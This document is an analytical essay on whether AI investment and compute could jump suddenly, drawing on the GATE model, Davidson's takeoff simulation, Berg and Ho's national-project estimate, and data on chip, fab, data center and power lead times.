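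### A model with no recognition lag

The estimate that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025 comes from a computer model called GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous). Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) explains how the model's three parts fit together. Investment in chips and research increases effective compute. More effective compute, whether used to train or run models, lets AI automate more tasks. This automation raises economic output, part of which is reinvested in AI.

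An imaginary *social planner*, who runs the whole economy for the benefit of an average household, decides how much to invest. In the standard version, the planner knows in advance exactly what each dollar of investment will achieve. Workers around the world earn about $50 trillion a year, so AI that could do all their work would be enormously valuable. Getting it even slightly sooner can justify a huge investment, so the planner starts spending long before AI produces much.

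GATE therefore supports only the first premise. It shows that a very large overhang is possible if AI can eventually automate all work. It cannot show that real investors would recognize this suddenly, because its planner knows it from the start.

*GATE* (2025) describes an optional version of the model in which investors lack some of this knowledge. They start with beliefs about how much compute automation will need and revise them as they see results. Potlogea and Ho reached their lower figure of about 15% of world output by assuming an even chance that AI would never automate more than 30% of tasks, and that developers would capture only part of the benefit of their research. The second assumption made little difference by itself, so nearly all of the drop from 24% came from the first. In the model, doubt about AI therefore accounts for more than a third, but less than half, of the gap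 between $25 trillion and what companies actually spend.

Epoch AI does not take the $25 trillion literally either. When it launched GATE, it called a similar result of nearly $20 trillion a year unrealistic, and it has since described the $25 trillion as dubious. In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, the economists who host *Empiricrafting*'s podcast say they almost fell out of their chairs at GATE's forecast of 23% world growth in 2027.

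The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed the model for Epoch AI, praised it but noted several weaknesses. It uses a planner instead of competing firms. It also treats the way people and AI depend on each other's work as fixed, although AI might start by helping experienced staff and end up managing or replacing them. Golub suspects many of the model's predictions could change if this relationship changed over time. He also doubts that the world invests too little in AI research, because developers do not pay for the risks they create for everyone else and some firms may invest too much in a race for monopoly profits.

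Potlogea and Ho mention other critics who complain that GATE leaves out the robots needed for physical work and the time businesses take to adopt new technology. Some AI researchers, by contrast, think the model is too conservative because AI could improve its own software very quickly.

The most serious problem for the recognition-lag explanation is that low investment could have other causes. Investors may have failed to see what AI is worth, but they may also expect new taxes or regulations, or doubt that robots will become cheap, and they may be right. GATE cannot distinguish between these explanations. If investors are right, the model greatly overstates how much investment would rise if they changed their minds about AI's value.

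### What spending shows about beliefs

Wachter and Wachter work in the opposite direction, using what companies actually spend to calculate what those companies must believe for the spending to make sense.

Wachter and Wachter's data cover Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. Together, the five companies spent about $150 billion a year on capital investment in 2022 and 2023, $226 billion in 2024 and $381 billion in 2025. They forecast about $755 billion for 2026. The $1.09 trillion for 2027 is Wachter and Wachter's estimate, because none of the companies has given an official forecast for that year.

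The calculation assumes that a company wants equipment in proportion to its productivity. If AI makes the company 2.7 times as productive, it wants 2.7 times as much equipment. It also has to replace what wears out. The increase in productivity that would justify the spending is then

$$\text{productivity multiple} = \frac{I/K + 1 - \delta}{1 + 3\delta}$$

*I* is total investment from 2024 to 2027, $2,452 billion. *K* is the equipment the companies had before the boom, which Wachter and Wachter estimate at $620 billion, and δ is the share of it that wears out each year, 25%. The answer is about 2.7. If managers expected much less than that, they would expect to lose money on their investments.

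This is a strong belief, but far weaker than the one built into GATE. If the AI sector became 2.7 times as productive and nothing else changed, the economy would grow by an extra 5 percentage points in total by 2030. In GATE's standard version, the economy grows by 23% in 2027 alone.

The timing of the spending does not look much like sudden recognition. The largest annual increase was the near-doubling forecast for 2026, far short of Christiano's condition for changing his mind. Wachter and Wachter note that if one big surprise had convinced everybody, standard economic models would predict a surge in investment followed by slower growth. Instead, investment grew by 51% in 2024 and 69% in 2025, and is forecast to grow by 98% in 2026.

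Companies could have accelerated their spending because each year's results made them more confident, or they may have decided early and then had to wait for chips and power. Both probably contributed, and spending data alone cannot separate them. AI spending may also have started rising earlier, even though total spending was flat in 2023. That total includes warehouses and offices, and Amazon's total fell by $11 billion that year, so other companies or departments may have been spending more on AI without raising the overall figure.

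The five companies also seem to differ in how much they expect from AI. Wachter and Wachter repeated the calculation for each company, assuming that it expected to be the only survivor. Amazon's spending implied a productivity multiple of 2.0, Alphabet's 3.1 and Oracle's 6.1. Some of this difference reflects how much equipment each company had before the boom, when Oracle had little. Even so, the range fits poorly with the idea that everyone reached the same conclusion at once.

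None of this shows whether the companies are right. Wachter and Wachter point out that the companies may be in a bubble, like the firms that laid far too much fiber-optic cable in the late 1990s. Cautious managers could equally be spending less on AI than they think it warrants.

### What could make recognition abrupt

The case for waiting depends on how much a delay would cost, and competition can greatly increase that cost. In the example of the $100 billion project, a year's delay reduced the return by 10%, but the loss might be much larger if a rival would use that year to take customers. At a 50% chance of success, the investor should skip the pilot and build everything at once if waiting would cost more than 30% of the return. The belief that a rival is about to build could therefore be enough to make an investor build at once, even if nobody has become more optimistic about AI.

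One company's decision can then force the others to act. Wachter and Wachter cite a 1980 result by Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz that companies in a winner-take-all research race invest more in total than they would if they cooperated. Each spends as though it may win most of the market, but only one can. The AI companies are building data centers for many of the same customers, so their spending could rise faster than their confidence in the technology.

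This is probably the best reply to the argument from staged investment, but the record since 2023 suggests that rivalry can raise spending only so fast. The largest technology companies were competing hard, yet their combined spending at most roughly doubled in any year. Rivals also compete for the same chips, so much of the new money in a race may go to higher prices.

A government could act more abruptly than thousands of separate investors because it can make a single decision and does not have to wait for revenue. Jones noted that the share of the US economy spent on the Apollo program would be worth about $1 trillion today, and Epoch AI accepts that a national AI project could pay for a much faster buildout than investors would.

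Governments can also be slow to act on things they already know. Yudkowsky himself complained in 2021 that the world was not rushing to build more vaccine factories once rich countries had most of the doses they needed. His view of institutions makes a long delay in recognizing AI's value more believable, but it also gives some reason to expect a slow response once they recognize it.

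## Compute that can be redirected at once

Suppose that investors or a government suddenly decide to spend far more on frontier AI. Chip factories take years to build, so a developer in a hurry would start with *redirectable compute*: chips that exist or are already on order, and that could move to one developer or one training run. How much the developer could gain follows from an identity:

$$\text{compute in the largest run} = \text{world compute} \times \text{share given to that run}$$

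World compute is the number of operations that all the world's AI chips could perform in a year. If they could perform 10²⁹ and the largest training run uses 10²⁶, the run's share is 0.1%. Raising that share to 1% makes the run ten times larger without any new chips. This might take only months, because it mostly requires contracts and engineering. But the share cannot rise above 100%, and its practical limit is much lower. World compute is not close to a limit, but it grows only as fast as the industry can make chips and find somewhere to run them.

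The strongest case for a jump therefore requires the share to be small when investors recognize AI's value and to rise quickly afterward.

### Davidson's wake-up

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, built this identity into a simulation of the world economy. In it, investment in AI follows its old trend until what Davidson calls *wake-up*, when major actors grasp AI's economic and strategic value. This happens when AI can readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks. Davidson values automating 1% of tasks at about $500 billion a year, so 6% would be worth roughly $3 trillion. He expected real investors to wake up by the time AI produced tens of trillions of dollars a year at the very latest, and probably much earlier, after impressive demonstrations.

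After wake-up, spending on the largest training run grows at 97% a year. Davidson uses continuous growth rates, where a rate *r* multiplies a quantity by *eʳ* in a year, so 97% means 2.6-fold growth. Of the 97 percentage points, 75 come from the rising share and 22 from growth in the world's output of chips. Once the share reaches its limit, spending grows at only 22% a year, or 1.25-fold. Davidson based the 22% on the growth of chip makers and of wartime munitions factories.

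Better chips arrive too slowly to help much at first. Davidson assumes growth in spending on chip research rises from about 4% to 17% a year after wake-up. But in his model, progress depends on all the research ever done, and the growth rate of that total takes about eight years to reach even 10%.

Davidson used a contractor's figures for 2022 to estimate how far the share could rise. The world's separate graphics processors could perform about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in a year of nonstop work. Adding the processors in phones and other devices raised the total to about 2 × 10²⁹. Davidson thought one training run could realistically use 10% of either total, such as 30% of the compute for four months. The largest known run had used about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so there was room for a 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold increase.

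He expected most of that room to disappear by 2030, because spending on the largest run would grow about 400-fold while world compute grew only fivefold. He therefore assumed one to three orders of magnitude of room if the wake-up came before 2030. He warned that estimates of world compute could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

It is less clear how quickly developers could use that room. From 2012 to 2018, the share grew at a continuous rate of about 150% a year, but Davidson expected slower growth because spreading one training run over more and more chips is a hard engineering problem. His *Takeoff speeds report*, which gives the details behind the model, uses 75% in its totals. Elsewhere, he guesses 110% for the same quantity and finds anything from 55% to 450% conceivable. The shorter summary is also inconsistent. It says the share triples each year, which is a continuous rate of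 110%, but gives the rate as 72%.

| Growth of the share (continuous) | Growth of the share per year | Time for a 100-fold rise in the share | Growth of compute in the largest run per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 1.7-fold | 8.4 years | 2.8-fold |
| 75% | 2.1-fold | 6.1 years | 3.4-fold |
| 110% | 3-fold | 4.2 years | 4.8-fold |
| 450% | 90-fold | 1 year | 144-fold |

The last column adds 22% for growth in chip output and 25% for the recent yearly improvement in computing per dollar. It does not include improvements in algorithms.

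Training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At Davidson's 75% rate, developers who have recognized AI's value would enlarge their training runs more slowly than real developers have for years. At 110%, they would roughly match the existing pace. Only the 450% rate produces a jump, since a 144-fold rise equals about 3.1 years of progress at the fivefold rate. Davidson's central figures therefore describe a catch-up at most, and only compared with a period of much slower growth.

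Some runs of Davidson's simulation still show a capability jump. Davidson and Epoch AI ran it 10,000 times with different assumptions. The median time between AI that can readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that can automate all of them was 2.9 years, but in a tenth of the runs it was less than ten months. Davidson attributes most of the cases under a year to two causes. In some, the effective FLOP gap between the two levels is small and the share of compute going to one training run can still rise a lot, so spending more on that run is nearly enough to close the gap. In others, AI is already doing much of the research on AI.

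The trigger is one of the model's weaker parts. The simulation calculates the compute needed to automate 6% of tasks from the amounts needed for 20% and 100%. If a user assumes the hardest tasks need 1,000 times more compute but leaves the 20% level unchanged, the model makes the easiest tasks easier to automate. Wake-up then comes about two and a half years earlier, even though nothing about investors has changed. Davidson does not model investors' incentives and calls his assumptions about investment "hacky".

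Real investors do not seem to have waited for AI to earn trillions. According to Epoch AI, AI capital spending was approaching $1 trillion a year in May 2026, when Anthropic's revenue was running at about $45 billion a year. AI may already be able to automate 6% of tasks, but nobody has a good way to measure this. Either way, spending has risen in steps over several years, while the model's growth rates change all at once.

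### One buyer and a year of chips

The *Takeoff speeds report* describes how the extreme case might happen. One large buyer makes a deal for most of TSMC's or Nvidia's output for a year, and uses the chips to train a model 100 times larger than any before it. If most of the gains in capability lie within that 100-fold increase, AI makes them in about a year.

When Davidson wrote this, the market for AI chips was probably worth about $20 billion a year, and one of the largest technology companies could have paid for most of it. Today, the same purchase would be much harder and would achieve less. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI chips tripled in 2025, to the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, so chip makers sold about 13 million H100-equivalents that year. If a buyer had taken 60% of them, or 8 million, and run them for 100 days at 30% of full speed, the training run would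 have used 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about 40 times as much as Grok 4. To get the chips, the buyer would have had to outbid the five largest cloud and internet companies, whose capital spending totaled about $380 billion that year.

Davidson concludes that the surest way to prevent his scenario is to build larger models before AI becomes very capable, because that uses up the room for a sudden scale-up in advance. But he adds that doing so could alert investors to AI's value and bring powerful AI forward by many years.

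In 2023, Paul Christiano said that if AI labs bought every available graphics processor, they would get an immediate boost, because they could train larger models the next year. For another boost, TSMC would have to make more chips, which is much slower. Further growth after that would require new factories, which is slower still. In the identity, the purchase raises the share once, while the later steps raise world compute.

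Christiano gave no figures for the size or timing of these steps, and the middle one has gone faster than his account suggests. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025. That is about 25 times the capacity Davidson gave for all discrete graphics processors in 2022, and he had expected only fivefold growth by 2030. Chip makers probably managed this partly by switching existing factories from other products to AI chips, which Davidson had already suspected was behind the growth of the AI chip market. Such switching is an intermediate step between redirecting finished chips and building new factories, and like the share, it can only go so far.

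### A national project

A government might be able to redirect more compute than any company. In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to develop human-level general AI. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, calculated that such a program could carry out a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027. That run would be about 500 times larger than any known when they published in July 2025, and about two years ahead of the trend.

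Berg and Ho reached this figure in two ways. The first is based on spending on the Apollo program, which at its peak took about 0.8% of US economic output. The same share today would be $244 billion a year. They assume three years of spending at that level, with 80% going to hardware, and chips that give 30% more computing per dollar each year. Using all the chips on one model for 100 days at 40% of full speed, with the faster 8-bit arithmetic that recent chips support, gives 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

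The second method starts with chips that American companies were going to buy anyway. Extrapolating from Nvidia's sales, Berg and Ho expected the United States to have the equivalent of 27 million H100s by the end of 2027. They say these could perform about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days. Under the first method's assumptions, the chips would perform about 1.9 × 10²⁹ FLOP in that time, which is closer to Berg and Ho's headline figure.

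The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts of power, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho argue that the government could supply this by giving the project priority access to new gas-fired power plants, or by taking electricity from existing ones. They therefore treat chips as the tighter limit.

Putting the country's AI chips under one organization would multiply the compute available for the largest run by four to five, even if the project received no extra power and devoted the same fraction of its chips to that run as the labs did. Berg and Ho equate this with about a year of normal growth. It is the purest example of redirection in their estimate, but it accounts for only a small part of the 500-fold rise. Most of the rest comes from buying new and better chips for two and a half years and using nearly all of them for one run.

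Spread evenly over those two and a half years, a 500-fold rise is 12-fold a year. Each year would bring about one and a half years of progress at the fivefold annual rate, so the rise would be a ramp. But the frontier could still jump if the project trained nothing large until the end and then put all its compute into a single run.

Berg and Ho assume full political support, and admit that the conditions that prompt such a project might also make it fail. A war over Taiwan could give the government a reason to start but cut off the supply of chips. A sudden increase in demand could raise chip prices. The project would also need experiments and trial runs at intermediate sizes, some of which have to happen one after another. Berg and Ho suggest that this is partly why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer to train and required more staff than expected.

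The private buildout has since overtaken much of the plan. The $755 billion that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle planned to invest in 2026 is roughly three times the yearly budget Berg and Ho imagined. Epoch AI estimates that the same five companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, which would be about 14 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that world compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. If the five companies' capacity grew at the same rate, it passed 27 million H100-equivalents around September 2026, more than a year before Berg and Ho's date. Some of those chips, however, are outside the United States.

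A government that started now would therefore add much less compute by spending money than by taking control of chips that companies already have. It would also start from a higher frontier. If developers have kept to the fivefold yearly trend since Grok 4, their largest runs now use around 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and a run of 2 × 10²⁹ would be about 40 times larger. That increase equals a little over two years of progress, too little to count as a jump even if it all came within one year.

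### How much of the world's compute the labs already use

Unless a government compels a transfer, frontier developers can get more of the world's chips only by buying or renting them. At the end of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% of the AI compute in operation, according to Epoch AI. The estimate is a range mainly because nobody knows how long it takes for new chips to be installed. About 16 million H100-equivalents were running if the delay was three months, or about 12 million if it was six.

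Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) later gave separate estimates for five labs at the same date:

| Lab | H100-equivalents in use | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| xAI (now part of SpaceX) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

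Together, these come to 6.1 million, or 38% of the world total if 16 million were running. The ranges for DeepMind and Meta are wide because outsiders do not know how Google and Meta divide their chips. Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers as well as business users of Google's own models. At Meta, the systems that choose posts and advertisements used about half of the compute in mid-2025.

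If OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had taken over every other AI chip in the world, their combined compute would have risen by a factor of three to five. At a growth rate of fivefold per year, that equals at most a year of progress. Merging all five labs would have given the merged lab 3.5 times OpenAI's compute, which equals less than ten months of progress.

A single training run appears to have far more room to grow. Grok 4's run used as much compute as about 53,000 H100s working for a year at 30% of full speed, or 0.3% of what the 16 million chips could do in that time. Raising this share to Davidson's limit of 10% would allow a run 30 times larger. If world compute also grew 2.6-fold in the same year, the largest run could be about 80 times larger. That would be 2.7 years of progress at the fivefold rate, just short of a jump. Grok 4 dates from 2025, so developers have probably used some of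 this room since then without publishing the figures.

The labs could use part of this room without buying more chips. If OpenAI had put all its chips into one training run for 100 days at the end of 2025, the run would have used about 4.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, nine times as much as Grok 4. But Epoch AI estimates that about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to serving its users, who now number around a billion. Most of the other half, which went to research, was probably used for experiments. To do the run, OpenAI would have had to cut off the customers who pay for the chips and stop the experiments it uses to learn how to train the model.

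OpenAI's leaders already believe that AI is enormously valuable, yet they give their largest training run only a small share of their chips. Late recognition of AI's value cannot explain that choice, so it probably wouldn't change if investors changed their minds. Much of the apparent room for a larger run is therefore not an overhang in the sense used here. A lab might still concentrate its chips if it believed that one very large run would decide a race, or if a government ordered it to.

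The chips outside the frontier labs are a better example of compute that is still available when AI's value is recognized late. Five companies hold 71% of the total, so a developer would need to persuade only a few owners. Money does not seem to be the immediate obstacle either. In *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, Hutcheson (2026) concludes from Anthropic's buildout that financing is unlikely to be the first limit on the growth of frontier compute.

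Anthropic's spending in 2026 shows how fast a buyer can add compute. In May, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, an xAI data center with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2. The price was up to $15 billion a year, almost as much as OpenAI spent on compute in all of 2025. Anthropic's quarterly compute spending was about $3 billion at the start of 2026, and in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts it at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter. Some of that increase came from higher prices. The Colossus deal moved chips from one frontier lab to another, so it allowed Anthropic to do larger training runs without raising the labs' combined share of compute.

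Adding up chips also exaggerates how many of them could work together. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains that H100-equivalents measure only how many operations a chip can perform at full speed. A million H100-equivalents might be a mixture of Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips in a dozen places. These chips could all serve customers or run separate experiments, but training one model on them would be much harder.

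Meanwhile, AI companies' ordinary purchases are shrinking the share of the world's compute that could still be redirected to them. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's grew about threefold in 2025. In a simple illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute between them. If their compute kept growing fourfold a year and the world's threefold, they would have about 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. If the world's compute grew 2.6-fold a year instead, they would reach 80% in a little over three years.

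Dylan Patel, who founded the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, also expects this to happen quickly. *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reports his forecast that OpenAI and Anthropic will take half of all new compute by the end of 2027 and control most of the world's usable compute by 2028. Because new chips do three to five times as much work per watt as the previous generation, half of the new capacity can provide more compute than everything installed before it. Such forecasts depend on the two companies' sales continuing to grow and on Google, Meta and the makers of cheaper open models not winning back customers.

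Once the labs' share of the world's compute stops rising, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's. For the labs' compute to keep quadrupling every year, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending annually, starting from the roughly $1 trillion that Epoch AI expects in 2027.

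## How long new chips, data centers and power take

How fast the world's AI compute can grow depends on *lead time*, the time from deciding to build something to having it work at scale. Newly convinced investors could turn their money into compute almost at once if lead times were a few months, but only gradually if lead times are several years.

### From an order to a finished chip

In 2025, Epoch AI estimated how lead times grow with the amount a lab invests in compute:

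| What the lab needs | Size of the investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | About zero |
| Purchased chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About half a year |
| A new data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data center or a power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | About 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

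Renting is quick because the chips are already running in someone's data center. A lab that buys tens of thousands of chips has to negotiate and then wait for delivery. Meta needed six months to add 10,000 chips to one of its research clusters. Much larger orders exceed the spare capacity of existing chip factories, or *fabs*.

To upgrade a fab, the owner installs newer equipment, including lithography machines, which use light to print circuits onto silicon wafers. Most of the new equipment comes from the Dutch company ASML, which delivers it 12 to 18 months after the order. Installing it and raising the *yield*, the share of chips that work, brings the total to about two years. Paying more may not shorten the wait. TSMC's finance chief said in October 2026 that equipment was in short supply, according to the earnings-call transcript 张 published in *台积电法说会*.

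The machines also need a clean room, a factory floor with almost no dust in the air. When the existing clean rooms are full, the company has to build another fab. Construction took about two and a half years in the United States between 2010 and 2020. Permits can add more time, since federal environmental reviews took four and a half years on average between 2010 and 2018. Epoch AI expects permits to be less of an obstacle in the current political climate.

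TSMC now plans to move faster than this. In October 2026, it announced another fab in Tainan, Taiwan, for 3-nanometer chips, the generation that most new AI chips use. Volume production should start in the first half of 2028, less than two years after the announcement. But TSMC was already building a fab in the same city and may have done much of the preparation before it told investors, so a company starting from nothing would probably need longer.

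Even a finished fab takes months to deliver its first chips. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers make the *logic die*, the piece of silicon that does the calculations, about 16 weeks before a chip ships. About eight weeks before shipping, they package it with *high-bandwidth memory*, stacks of memory chips that supply data quickly enough to keep the logic die busy. Logic, memory and packaging have separate production lines, and an AI chip needs all three:

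$$\text{AI chips} = \min(\text{logic},\ \text{memory},\ \text{packaging})$$

Each term is the number of chips that the supply of one input can support. If there is enough logic for 10 million chips, packaging for 8 million and memory for 6 million, the industry can make only 6 million, and another logic fab would not increase that number.

Packaging seems to be the easiest of the three to expand. TSMC could process 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month with CoWoS, its main packaging method, at the end of 2023 and 65,000 to 75,000 two years later. Chip designers can also use other suppliers. Nvidia has used the American company Amkor, and Google and Amazon are starting to use an alternative from Intel, according to *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026). Memory is harder to expand because memory makers have run out of clean-room space, as TSMC has.

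### From a building site to a working data center

While manufacturers make the chips, a developer can prepare the site, the building and the power supply. A large data center needs about a gigawatt of power, roughly the output of a big nuclear reactor. Epoch AI (2025) found that companies can build one in two years or less. They spend the last part of that time fitting out the interior, installing the racks of chips and connecting the network. When Epoch AI tracks construction from satellite images, it assumes this work takes 150 days after the roof is finished, or longer if the cooling or power equipment is late.

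Supplying power can take longer than constructing the data center. The largest American power plants have taken two to six years to build. Epoch AI uses a figure near the low end in its table because it expects strong demand from AI to remove some of the obstacles. A developer that relies on the grid may also have to wait for the local utility to build power lines and substations.

The alternative is to generate electricity on site, usually with gas turbines, but turbine makers can't expand quickly either. In Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, the AI policy researcher Lennart Heim expects that they would think a customer who asked for several times their normal output was joking, because their industry has been flat for a decade. Reopening a retired plant is faster than building one, but the number of retired plants is limited.

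Since much of this work can happen at the same time, the slowest part largely determines the total:

$$\text{total time} \approx \max(\text{chips},\ \text{building},\ \text{power}) + \text{installation}$$

Suppose chips take 6 months to arrive, the building takes 14 and the power supply takes 24, all starting at the same time, and installation then takes 3 more. The data center opens after 27 months. Putting up the building in half the time would make no difference, because the power supply would still take 24 months. If the chips had to come from a new fab that took four and a half years to build and then four months to make them, the data center would open after just over five years.

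Developers can shorten the total time by starting some stages early. For example, they can apply for permits before they have all the money, or open a large site one building at a time. Epoch AI thinks enough spending and political will could also shorten the schedule, though it has little evidence on how much time extra money saves.

The best-known example of a fast build is xAI's Colossus. xAI had tried to rent computing power from Oracle to train Grok 3, but decided it could move faster by buying its own. It finished the first phase, with more than 100,000 H100s, in 122 days. A project of that size usually takes one to two years.

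xAI built its Colossus data center in 122 days, but it sped up only the construction. It filled the building with chips that Nvidia's suppliers could already make. If every lab had built a data center that quickly, most of the buildings would have stood partly empty while the labs waited for chips. Colossus is therefore good evidence of how quickly one determined buyer can add compute, but much weaker evidence of how quickly the whole industry can.

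Epoch AI estimates that the record for computing capacity in one data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year. The estimate rests on ten records, and when Epoch AI allowed for errors in the data, most of its results fell between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold a year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), an earlier study of a longer period, found a doubling every nine months, or about 2.5-fold a year. It measured individual supercomputers instead of whole sites, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that growth was slowing as projects got larger.

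Colossus 2 had no computing capacity at the end of February 2025. It had the equivalent of 280,000 H100s by October 2025 and 560,000 by April 2026, and Epoch AI expected it to reach 1.1 million that July. Other companies' largest sites are taking longer. Epoch AI does not expect any data center to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, when new sites for Google and others should open. Meta's Hyperion, in development since at least 2024, should have the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s at the start of 2028.

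### Testing the trillion-dollar forecast

In Epoch AI's table, each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. This added time matters more if investors fund the buildout in stages, because they have to wait longer to see what each stage earns before they pay for the next.

In 2025, Epoch AI used the rule to forecast when a lab would own a trillion dollars' worth of compute. It estimated that OpenAI had over $15 billion worth, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, reaching a trillion would take

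$$\frac{\ln(1000/15)}{\ln 2.2} \approx 5.3 \text{ years}$$

which gives a date around the end of 2030. After allowing for longer lead times, Epoch AI moved the date to about 2035.

The size of this delay is less certain than the rule suggests. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion is a 67-fold increase, or 1.8 orders of magnitude, so the rule alone adds a little under two years to the lead time. The forecast adds about five years because Epoch AI lets the delays accumulate from one step to the next. Epoch AI also says at one point in the same article that a tenfold increase adds eight months instead of a year, and that four months is plausible.

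So far, growth has been faster than in either version of the forecast. Reaching a trillion dollars in 2035 requires average growth of only about 1.5-fold a year. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025, and Anthropic's compute spending has been growing at a similar pace. Neither figure is exactly comparable to the forecast, because higher prices account for some of the increase in spending, and better chips make computing power grow faster than its cost. Even so, both figures make it unlikely that a slowdown had already begun.

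Construction has also kept up fairly well. In 2025, Epoch AI expected Hyperion to take until late 2029 or 2030, but it now expects completion in 2028. The developer Crusoe aimed to bring its campus in Abilene, Texas, which OpenAI uses, to 1.2 gigawatts by 2026. The computing equipment there could draw about 824 megawatts in November, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Cooling and other losses bring the total to 1.0 to 1.2 gigawatts, close to the target.

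There are some signs of the slowdown ahead. If Colossus 2 reached 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026 and Hyperion reaches 3.7 million in January 2028, the record for a single site will have grown about 2.2-fold a year. Epoch AI describes this as a pause followed by a return to the trend, and expects growth no faster than the trend through 2028. The power available at the largest site should roughly double, from 1,037 megawatts at Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle data center in November 2026 to 2,263 megawatts at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin in 2028. These estimates could easily be off by a third.

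Financing may also cause delays. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* summarizes the organization's June 2026 projection that the combined capital spending of the five largest cloud and internet companies would exceed their cash from operations in the third quarter. The companies would then have to draw on savings or raise outside money, and lenders may insist on paying in stages.

Fabs might hold back growth even if spending does not slow. Epoch AI assumed that a lab would need entirely new fabs once it invested about $300 billion. But all the labs depend on the same few fabs, and the five companies' combined plans for 2026 alone came to more than twice that amount. Together, the labs could face the longest lead times in the table well before any one of them reached $300 billion.

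### Where Davidson's 22% comes from

In Davidson's simulation, chip production grows by 22% a year after wake-up. This rate, like the others here, is continuous. His *Takeoff speeds report* derives it from four kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | Measured growth | Range Davidson took from it |
|---|---|---|
| Sales of all semiconductors | 6% (2012–2020), 18% (2018–2020) | 5–20% |
| TSMC's revenue | 14% (2011–2021), 29% (2019–2021) | 15–30% |
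| Munitions production in the Second World War | Mostly 20–45% | 20–30% |
| Time to build a fab | 14–35% | 10–25% |

Semiconductor sales were the least useful, because low demand may have held them back. Demand limited TSMC less, because it could grow by taking customers from its rivals. Its capital spending was growing by 35% a year, which suggested it was producing more and not just charging more. But its workforce grew by only 8% a year, and Davidson doubted that output could grow by 30% a year for long without more staff.

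Munitions makers show how quickly an industry can expand when governments will buy everything it makes. American munitions output grew by as much as 80% a year, though it started from a much smaller share of the economy. Davidson chose a range toward the low end because munitions makers could refit existing factories, while advanced chips need specialized factories and a far more complicated supply chain.

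The fab figures come from a calculation. If the number of fabs doubles every *T* years, the continuous growth rate is

$$r = \frac{\ln 2}{T}$$

Fabs take two to five years to build. If the staff of each existing fab can help set up another in that time while also training people to run it, the number of fabs doubles every two to five years, a continuous growth rate of 35% to 14% a year. Davidson thought this assumption was optimistic.

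He then left out semiconductor sales and averaged the midpoints of the other three ranges: (22.5 + 25 + 17.5) / 3 ≈ 22. He said he would be surprised by a true figure below 10% or above 40%, and he called the estimates in this part of his report wild guesses based on weakly relevant data. The average looks more exact than the evidence behind it, since he chose each range by judgment.

TSMC's recent growth is well above 22%. Its revenue in dollars is on course to rise by 44% in 2026, according to *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026). That is a continuous growth rate of 36%, which is higher than either TSMC figure Davidson used but below his upper limit. Some of the rise may come from higher prices and from customers moving to more expensive generations of chips, so output has probably grown more slowly than revenue.

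TSMC is also investing more. It spent $40.9 billion on capital investment in 2025 (TSMC, 2026) and plans to spend $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026. Forecasts for 2027 range from $75 billion to $90 billion. Much of this money will pay for fabs that do not yet make chips.

### Capacity taken from other chips

The 2.6-fold growth in world compute over the year to November 2026 is a continuous rate of about 96%. Davidson's 22% for chip production and 25% for improvements in computing per dollar add up to 47%, or 1.6-fold growth. TSMC's faster expansion accounts for perhaps 14 of the remaining 49 percentage points. Most of the rest probably comes from manufacturers making AI chips instead of other chips. Davidson suspected the same of growth in the AI chip market in his day, which was about 30% a year, so he left it out of his estimate.

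Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest AI chip designers used only about 12% of the world's advanced logic wafers, or around 400,000 out of 3.2 million to 3.5 million. If logic had been the only constraint, AI chip production could have grown about eightfold without a new fab. But those companies already used more than 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and high-bandwidth memory, so they could raise production only a little until suppliers of packaging and memory expanded.

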